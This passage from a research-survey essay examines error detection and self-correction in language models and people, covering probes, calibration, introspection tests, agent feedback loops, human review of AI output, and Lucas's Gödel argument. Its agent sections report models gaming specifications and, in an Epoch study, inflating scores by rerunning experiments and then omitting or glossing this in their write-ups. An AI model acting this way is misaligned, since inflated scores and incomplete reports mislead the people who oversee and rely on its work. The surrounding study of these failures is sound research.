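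A probe can score well without having found a signal of error, because other features of an answer correlate with being wrong. Long solutions are wrong more often, for example, so a probe that measured only length would beat guessing. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy but was responding entirely to the format of the tasks.

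Subhnil and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier that used only features of the written solution, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Adding the hidden states improved the score, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, likewise compared hidden states with a strong classifier based on externally observable features. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice.

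These comparisons measure how much a probe can learn that can't be learned from the output, not how much the model registers. If a model detects an error and writes "wait", the text classifier can use that word. The more a model acts on its error signal, the less a probe of its hidden states will seem to add.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation, since a probe might detect hard questions rather than wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that run their activity through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty. But they could still help separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

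The signal is also coarse. Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue their failed solutions from many different points to see where success became unlikely. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. In other solutions, the model could have succeeded until one step made success unlikely. In a third group, the "near misses", it could still have succeeded at every point they tested. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step as probably correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. No single probe located the step that ruined a solution better than a rule that predicted a late step from the solution's length alone.

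So these probes often detect that a solution is wrong but can't locate the error, much as a person can sense a mistake without identifying it. A probe's results also depend on how the researcher trained it. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, rated the solutions ruined by one step as more likely to be wrong than the near misses.

### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

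A model's confidence can be well calibrated, matching how often its answers are right, without helping anyone find its errors. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right. They get 76 of the 80 easy questions right, but only 4 of the 20 hard ones.

| Model | Confidence on the 80 easier questions | Confidence on the 20 harder ones | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
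| B | 95% | 20% | 0.875 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.875 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which answers to check. Model B is also calibrated, and its confidence separates most of its right answers from its wrong ones. Model C is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97%, yet it ranks its answers exactly as B does. Rechecking every answer with confidence below 95% would cover 16 of its 20 errors. For self-correction, discrimination matters more than calibration, provided the model uses a suitable cutoff for rechecking.

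*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, reported that language models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from those they didn't. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that how much a model seems to know depends heavily on how researchers measure its confidence. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of their ratings fell on just three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently produced more informative ratings.

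The survey also compares studies using the M-ratio, a measure from research on people. It is 1 if someone's confidence captures all the information behind their choice of answer, and lower if some is lost. Models' stated confidence gave M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while the probabilities models assigned to their tokens gave about 0.85 to 1.05. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it suggests that models' stated confidence may leave out some of the information in their probabilities.

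Better reasoning doesn't always improve self-assessment. In one study in the survey, long reasoning improved models' answers on digit-manipulation tasks but made the models worse at judging which answers were right. Another study found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. Models did better than people at some tasks, such as predicting American football results, though those experiments were small.

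### Whether models act on the signal

A model that doubts an answer can keep it or withdraw it. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and understanding other people. In five of the areas, the model had to say after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. The main measure was

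withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdrew half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones would score 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this, averaging 39.4, and seven other models averaged more than 20. These eight models' decisions to withdraw an answer depended at least partly on whether it was right. Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek's R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the areas.

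The battery follows Nelson and Narens in separating monitoring from control, and Cacioli interprets the models that kept every answer as having monitoring without control. They might equally have had no monitoring, because a test of behaviour can't detect a signal that never affects behaviour. R1's behaviour is more like control without monitoring, although Cacioli suspects that its long reasoning raised so many doubts that it withdrew answers as a general policy.

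The most accurate models weren't the best at withdrawing errors. Leaving R1 aside, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for its withdraw delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for its delta. But accurate models make few errors, which makes their deltas unreliable. Claude Sonnet's best delta was 93 points, on a set of 88 questions about comparing quantities and similar tasks, where it made two errors (97.7% accuracy). It would get that delta by withdrawing both errors and 6 of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the errors, its delta would have been 43.

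In the sixth area, models chose whether to answer directly, take a hint first, or decline. A correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, while declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet answered 98.6% of the questions directly, which Cacioli takes as evidence that it monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its approach. But under these rules, a model with more than an even chance of being right should always answer directly. Claude Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1, so it may have judged correctly that it rarely needed a hint.

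Some errors seem to have produced no useful doubt. On six misleading questions about learning a rule, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet on all of them. This resembles people's confidence that the ball costs 10 cents. Cacioli didn't give the battery to people, so the results can't show whether people would have withdrawn more of their errors than the models did.

### Present but unused

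A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers train it on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, and those labels may teach it to combine the model's activations in a way that no part of the model does. Even when the pattern is strong, later layers may not use it. Similarly, an electrode on someone's scalp picks up a signal but doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with it.

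*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that reasoning models' hidden states encode whether their answers are correct. Yet the models kept rechecking correct answers they had given with high confidence. Using a probe to decide when to stop them shortened their output. The models had the information they needed to stop, but didn't use it efficiently.

Models can also fail to use information they have about the right answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes research by Gekhman and colleagues in which models ranked the right answer to a factual question highest internally, yet systematically failed to write it. The models had a better answer to replace their error with, so the failure came at the last step.

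*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found internal signals that predicted errors early in a model's reasoning, even though the text gave no sign of them. Four attempts to correct the reasoning by changing the model's internal activity all failed, and the paper concludes that the signals are "diagnostic rather than causal". The failures show that altering an error signal isn't an easy way to repair reasoning, but not that the signal has no effect. It might make a model hesitate or recheck without indicating the right step. The interventions may also have changed a pattern that accompanies the signal the model uses, rather than the signal itself.

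There is direct evidence that at least one model uses an inner signal of error. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's method to train a model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and traced how it decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, stopped the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in the base model and in a general R1 model.

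Checking a Countdown answer means comparing a result with a target already in the context. People also find this kind of error easier to detect. Lee and colleagues' finding doesn't show that a model has an equally effective signal when it misunderstands a problem.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a probe of a model's hidden states can predict whether the model will manage to correct an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 for substitute answers and substantially lower for the model's own answers. The model's stated confidence and its verdict on whether the answer was right predicted successful correction no better, or hardly better, than chance. So the hidden states held information about the model's ability to fix an error that was missing from its verdict.

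The models' internal activity differs between true and false continuations, and some models act on the difference. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's claim that nothing inside a model separates the two is therefore wrong as a general claim. But the signals are imperfect, and models vary widely in what they do with them.

### Asking a model about its own states

When a model writes "I'm not sure", the words may come from an inner signal, or the model may have learned that people write them about similar questions. Ackerman avoids self-reports because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce convincing introspective answers without self-knowledge.

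Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to watch you or ask. If a model's self-report comes from privileged access, it should draw on something that an outsider with the same text doesn't have.

One apparent success failed this test. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks its tokens. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that such reports can be correct without introspection. A model tended to report a low temperature after a request for a "factual" sentence, and another model could judge the temperature just as well from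 the same request and sentence. They propose counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

Other tests have given mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

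### Inserting a thought

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, devised a more direct test (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). Lindsey put a known concept into a model's activity to see whether the model noticed. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked what it detected. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activity of one layer while the model read the question and replied.

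A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. This rule excluded replies in which the model could have noticed the concept by reading its own output. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

In one of the failures, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state. It continued, "wait, that's odd", and reported the injected thought. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection because the model corrected itself only after the word appeared.

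The models noticed injected concepts mostly when the prompt told them what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was "experiencing anything unusual", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model notices errors, rather than injected concepts. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was identical in both cases, so the model must have used something else as well.

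This is a little like how Levelt thought people catch their slips, by comparing a word with what they meant to say. The parallel is weaker than it sounds, though, because the added pattern may have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, and a model could judge how well a word fits without keeping any record of its intentions.

### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense: privileged access and what they call second-order computation. The second condition means that the model's report must come from a representation about another of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its hidden states, but that isn't enough to count as introspection.

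They explain the second condition with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of a network's activity exceeds a limit. The program could detect injections reliably, and its message would depend on the network's internal state, but it wouldn't represent that state as a thought or as anything else. An accuracy score can't distinguish such a program from real self-monitoring.

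Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels calculated from their own hidden states. One set of labels came from short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". Classifiers that saw only the input, not the later layers, predicted one kind of label as well as the models did. When the researchers made another kind of label arbitrary, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have learned the task from the text without monitoring their own hidden states.

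Concept injection avoids that objection, because the injected pattern isn't in the text. But in Lindsey's design, every trial with an injection was also an unusual trial. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both distinguished injections from ordinary trials well, but when those were the only two options, they often classified gaslight trials as injections. When the models could also choose "textual manipulation", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

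Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only detect that something is irregular. They don't claim that the models can't introspect, and they acknowledge that a real self-monitor could identify what it was thinking without identifying where the thought came from. They couldn't test the versions of Claude that Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activity.

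A general sense of irregularity might still be useful for self-correction. A pupil who feels that 75 looks low can recheck the answer without knowing whether the feeling comes from the digits or from a memory of forgetting to carry. A model that had a similar sense and used it to recheck its work would have a form of error detection, even if it failed Singh and colleagues' second condition.

### Replies and a year of results

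Irregularity alone can't explain how Claude named the injected concepts. A sceptic could answer that the injection separately makes the model's state unusual, which leads to "yes", and makes the injected word more likely, which supplies the name. Lindsey tried to rule out related explanations. Injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to have noticed it. With that prompt, the model still detected 18% of the injections. But Lindsey concedes that these experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own thoughts as thoughts.

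Researchers have since disputed whether the effect is specific to introspection in open models. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues found that an open model almost always denied noticing an injection when they simply asked, although the injection slightly raised the probability of "yes". The shift was smaller on control questions unrelated to introspection. They regard this as a hidden ability that the right prompt can bring out. *Introspection or entropy?* also tested whether injections merely disturb the model's output and push it toward "yes" on any question. It concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

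Sceptics also question why training would produce introspection, since a model learns to predict text written by others and looking inward seems to bring no advantage. In a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a reader replied that this text contains many examples of people introspecting. The reader granted that predicting such passages teaches a model to act like someone who introspects, but argued that if the model's processing were already similar enough to human thought, actually introspecting might be the easiest way to do this convincingly. This is a possible route to introspection, but the argument gives no reason to think that models' processing is similar enough.

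In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of the concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the models' apparent success at introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test this way, so Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models really are different.

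This is a reasonable conclusion about the evidence from self-reports, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that models contain and sometimes use information about their errors. When Lee and colleagues disabled a few of their model's components, it stopped verifying its answers, and that result doesn't depend on whether the model could have described what those components did.

### The same standards for people

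Human introspection isn't a reliable standard either. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists think it is "an elaborate illusion". Singh and colleagues point to research in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour and judged how well they had memorised something by how familiar it felt, without consulting the memory itself.

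Many human error signals would fail the tests that sceptics set for models. If the error-related negativity, the brain's quick reaction to a wrong keypress, reflects only a conflict between two responses, the brain can produce it without representing anything as a mistake. It would then fail Singh and colleagues' second condition for introspection, but psychologists still study it as a form of error monitoring.

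People can also use an error signal without being able to report it, as when they correct a mistaken eye movement without noticing the mistake. When Logan and Crump's typists reported errors, they relied on the screen, which any observer could have seen, so their reports showed no privileged access.

Lindsey excluded replies in which a model noticed the injected concept only after writing the word, because noticing it that way isn't purely internal. The exclusion makes sense in a test of introspection. But if speakers catch their slips by listening to themselves, as Levelt thought, applying the same rule in a test of human self-correction would exclude many of the corrections people make.

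## How far do people and models depend on outside checks, and do their corrections last?

Speakers can catch a slip by listening to themselves, but flaws in their reasoning are harder to notice. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that this is because reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. A listener who believed everything would be easy to mislead, so listeners had to become good at judging other people's reasons. Speakers had to find persuasive reasons, and looking for weak points in their own case doesn't help much with that.

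If this is right, people should find faults more easily in other people's arguments than in their own. In the studies that Mercier and Sperber review, people defending their views on questions such as why children fail at school generally didn't anticipate objections. In another experiment, every participant quickly found objections to a claim that wasn't theirs. The results of the swapped-argument study by Trouche and colleagues, who included Mercier, fit the same pattern.

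### Finding errors in groups

In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is behind it.

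About 10% of people solve this task alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups succeeded about 80% of the time. It is hard to explain this by groups adopting a right answer that one member already had, because at the 10% rate a group of five has only a 41% chance of including someone who can solve the task. Unless these participants were much better at the task than most people, some groups must have found an answer that none of their members started with. Mercier and Sperber say this can happen when several members are each partly right and discussion removes the wrong parts.

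In transcripts of the discussions, most group members changed their minds only after someone thoroughly convinced them their first answer was wrong, so they don't seem to be just deferring to whoever sounds cleverest. Extra motivation is also an unlikely explanation, because paying people to reason well mostly doesn't improve their answers.

These results come from problems with a provably right answer, and groups have a much more mixed record on other tasks. When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to strengthen the shared opinion, since each member hears new reasons for it and nobody challenges those reasons. Other people are therefore most useful as a check when they disagree, whether or not Mercier and Sperber are right about how reasoning evolved.

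Teams that include AI systems also share the work of correction. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes teams of several AI agents and one person running X-ray experiments. At least two participants were involved in making, noticing or fixing the error in 59–68% of corrections, depending on the experiment. One participant did all three in only 7–13%. The person once gave a value off by a factor of ten, and one agent caught the error and another confirmed it. In another case, the person noticed the measurements drifting toward one kind of structure, and the agents then found and fixed a bias in how they collected data.

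The study counted only corrections that appeared in the team's messages and actions. It missed errors that an agent fixed in its chain of thought or that the person fixed before typing, so the true share of self-contained corrections is probably higher.

### What a test supplies

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as editing files or running programs. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result enters the model's context as text. The model then uses that result to produce its next step, and the loop continues until the model stops or the time or money runs out.

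Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order. Its code returns the middle item without sorting the list first. The agent runs a test, and the software reports that for the list 3, 1, 2 the function returned 1 instead of 2.

The message shows the model that the function is wrong and gives one example of the failure. It doesn't mention sorting, so the model still has to work out why the function returned 1, add the missing step and run the test again. The test then passes, but the function is still wrong. It returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5, and no test covers lists of even length. The model could also have passed the test without fixing anything, by making the function return 2 whenever it received 3, 1, 2.

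A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, helps more with locating errors. It stops at a step it can't verify and shows what remains to be proved. The model still has to find a valid step. The checker also can't check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple loop of this kind. *Part III: From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist*, an online guide, describes how the agent reads the record of earlier experiments, edits one file of training code, and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. The agent then keeps or discards the edit based on a score for how well that model predicts unseen text. In the first round, it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements worth keeping.

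About 97% of the 700 experiments produced nothing worth keeping. That failure rate would be a serious problem for an agent that had to trust its own judgement, but this one could use a reliable score to identify the changes that helped. Some changes will look good by luck in that many attempts, but the 20 improvements also worked on larger models, so luck is unlikely to explain most of them.

However, the score isn't the only thing that affects how well a model does. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models work unattended on a similar task in 153 runs, some lasting eight days. All the models could measure their progress, but the best did far better than the rest, and no run found a fundamentally new method.

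Agents can also engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a target without doing what people wanted. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 did best, but according to the title, it also engaged in specification gaming.

### Whether the agent has prompted itself

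When an AI agent runs a test, the result comes from outside the model, but the decision to run it may come either from the model or from software that runs tests after every edit. A model that decides to run a test is in the same position as someone who adds up a bill and then checks it on a calculator. Most people would say that this person had checked the sum without being asked.

The user's first request doesn't change this, because asking for a median function gives the agent no hint that it has forgotten to sort the list. An instruction to test every change is closer to a prompt, because it sets in advance when the agent will check.

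Training can have much the same effect as an instruction. A model that has learned to run tests after every edit may do so as often when its code is right as when it is wrong, which would be control without monitoring. To find out whether an agent runs tests because it has detected a possible error, researchers could compare how often it runs them after faulty and correct edits. Kou and colleagues did something similar with the word "wait".

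An agent that tests its work purely out of habit still prompts itself in the sense that matters for the everyday claim, because nobody had to ask it to. People also check many things out of habit, such as whether they have locked the front door, so it would be odd to hold models to a higher standard.

### Work without a clear test

The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the more open-ended task of inventing a better method for one stage of training language models. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

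Both models could run experiments and read the scores, so they had plenty of external feedback. But scores vary by chance between training runs, so repeating nearly the same run many times and keeping the best result can make a useless method look good. Both models repeated runs in this way, and the records of their work show that they recognised it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

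Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye don't know whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, being better at noticing errors wouldn't have fixed the inflated scores, because the models had already noticed what was wrong with them.

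People also select their most striking results, as Simine Vazire admitted doing in the study whose finding she gave up. Epoch's test doesn't show that people would usually have done better than the models, because it compared the models with a published success. Many human teams with the same computing budget might also have failed to match it.

Bad results can also mislead an agent, because a failed experiment often doesn't show whether the problem is the idea or its implementation. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Since the method had worked for the people who invented it, Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a good idea because of a fault in its own code.

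*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports the opposite problem. Agents spent days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their write-ups and continued in the same unpromising directions. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The other spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining time, about 100 hours. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with different agent software, and nearly all the same failures recurred.

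So feedback that requires interpretation helps these agents much less than a failed test does. Those models were a few months old by December 2026, but newer ones also have trouble with less structured work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But uncorrected errors are only one of many reasons a model can fall short.

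### How well people check AI answers

When no program can judge an AI system's work, people usually have to judge it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems already in use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people can add, using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system had lied or whether its plan was safe. Committees of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet.

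People and Sonnet often made different mistakes. The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either the committee or Sonnet had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Combining two models in the same way would have helped less, because Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's. A second model may therefore be a weaker check than a person of similar accuracy.

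But people became worse at correcting Sonnet when Sonnet helped them. In one condition, it gave them up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. With this help, the committees' accuracy was only 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions it had got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When the right answer was on the list but wasn't Sonnet's first choice, people rarely picked it. On the questions about lying, they picked it 11% of the time, though choosing at random from the list would have found it at least a third of the time.

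The unaided committees never saw Sonnet's verdict, so their 36.7% measures how often they could have supplied a correction, which may differ from how often they would have objected to a wrong answer they were shown. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison between aided and unaided people as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks on which models make many mistakes.

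Wrong advice can also make people doubt themselves less. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. When the advice was available, people almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline more often, but still much less often than they did without AI.

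Two of these researchers, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, had also written that people can refrain from judging while language models must predict. Their experiments suggest that people refrain much less when they have a fluent answer in front of them.

Checking finished work is difficult even for people who know it is their job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. Some of its programs failed visibly, while others had defects that caused no obvious failure. People often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the particular fault. For a function that computes a median, this would be like running it on 3, 1, 2 and never trying a list of even length. Some people also misread the evidence when they had it.

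### Whether corrections last

A person who learns that a median requires a sorted list may remember it for years, but explaining this to a language model normally affects only that conversation. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between improving an answer while the model is running, which leaves the model itself unchanged, and changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

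Developers can make a correction last without retraining by having the model write it down. Reflexion's notes carried corrections between attempts at the same task, and a memory file carries them into later conversations. The model or the user saves a note, and the software adds it to the context when a new conversation begins or retrieves it when it seems relevant. The model then reads it like any other text.

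A saved note can prevent a repeated error only if it contains the right lesson, the software retrieves it, and the model applies it. The note "Sort the list in the median function" would be useless for a different function. "Try lists of odd and even length" would help more widely, but the model would have to recognise when it was relevant.

Models can struggle to apply a note even within one conversation. The models that Weatherhead and colleagues tested often repeated a failure they had just written down, and some models in the writing tests by Jiang, Liu and colleagues returned to drafts with known faults. The strongest models in those writing tests rarely failed, so repetition isn't inevitable. But these tests gave models their feedback directly, so they don't show how often a memory file would prevent the same error a month later, when the software would first have to find the right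 note.

Memory can preserve errors as well as corrections. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls it "contamination" when an agent stores something wrong and later reuses it. For example, an agent could fail once with a good method, record that the method doesn't work, and never try it again. To measure contamination, the paper suggests recording how often agents keep wrong information, use it, and retract it.

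Training a model on past errors changes its parameters, so the effect lasts from one conversation to the next. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the human method in Epoch's test, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested training on failed solutions. These methods make a kind of error less common, but they don't guarantee that the model will never repeat a particular error.

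Such training can be automatic and still depend on outside checks. Yang and colleagues count it as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when a separate program or another model judges the answers. By that standard, a student who practises alone with an answer key is also self-improving.

People don't reliably remember their corrections either. In 2011 the psychologists Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh gave people the right answers to science questions that those people had got wrong. People corrected fewer of these errors when retested a week later than when retested immediately. When they still got a question wrong after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been confident in it. People sometimes repeat errors much sooner. In the puzzle experiment by LeGris and colleagues, some people resubmitted a grid they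 already knew was wrong.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. The students Wirtz and colleagues tested misremembered the results of changing their answers, which would have discouraged them from making useful corrections in the next exam.

Still, people have an advantage over a model that relies on notes, because they can learn from a correction without deciding to record it and may recall it in a situation that no note would have mentioned. Once training has fixed an error in a model, though, every copy of the new version has the correction. People have to pass corrections on to one another, and a scientist who stops believing a finding may never publish the doubt.

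## Does correcting oneself require something no program has?

Some philosophers would deny that a language model had corrected itself even if it could run tests, keep notes and repair its errors as reliably as any person. Most of their arguments concern normative standing, meaning whether the model was ever committed to its first answer and whether it changed that answer for a reason. The oldest argument instead relies on a mathematical proof to set limits on what any machine could do.

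### Lucas on fallible minds

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules. If such a system can handle simple arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there is a sentence in it that amounts to "The system cannot prove this sentence." Proving the sentence would lead to a contradiction, so the system can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. Lucas's argument runs roughly like this:

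1. Whatever a machine can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person's mind is not that machine, nor any other machine that someone might propose.

Lucas appeals to self-correction when he answers an objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but he calls their contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies". He says people give up one half of a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent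 machine would assert both halves and anything else. He concludes that people are fallible, which isn't the same as being inconsistent.

Lucas accepts that there could be a "fallible but self-correcting machine" and holds only that Gödel's theorem would still apply to it. He needs self-correction to show that people are consistent underneath their mistakes, but it doesn't, because someone who removes every contradiction they notice may have others they never notice. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. He replies that people are resolved to root out any inconsistency they find, but that shows only that they try to be consistent.

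The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a later reply in which Lucas says we may have to assume our own consistency before we can think at all, much as we assume the uniformity of nature. That assumption could still be false. The encyclopedia also describes an objection by Paul Benacerraf. To construct the Gödel sentence for your own mind, you would first have to understand the formal system your mind follows, which may be too complicated for anyone to understand. If so, you could be a machine and never find your own Gödel sentence.

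### A machine that takes back its answers

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that accepts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that such a machine must proceed either at random or by rules, and that if it follows rules, Gödel's method works on it as it does on any other machine.

That doesn't follow, because a machine can change its answers, while a formal system never takes back a theorem. Suppose a machine has to report, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop. It starts by answering "never" for all of them. It then runs them all, a little at a time, and changes a program's answer to "stops" if that program stops. Each answer changes at most once, and each is eventually right. Alan Turing's work implies that no machine could get all the answers right if it could never change one. This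 machine's final answers therefore don't correspond to the theorems of any formal system that Gödel's theorem covers, so Lucas's first premise is false of it.

The machine even gets Gödel sentences right, since each one amounts to the claim that a search for a certain proof will never stop. Lucas could fairly object that the machine doesn't see that these sentences are true, because it only guesses "never" and happens not to have to withdraw the guess. No one can tell from watching the machine which of its answers are final, but people who revise their beliefs often can't tell which of those beliefs are final either.

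Lucas pointed out that Rogers's machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence. The negation is false but never leads to a contradiction, so the machine would never drop it. A person or language model that checked its reasoning only for contradictions would miss such errors too.

Lucas also argues that a machine can't take its own performance into account "without thereby becoming a different machine", while a mind can do this without an extra part. He is thinking of a machine that gains an axiom, but a language model uses the same network to reread its answer of 75 and change it to 85. If the change in its context makes it a different machine, then by the same reasoning a pupil becomes a different person by remembering the carry.

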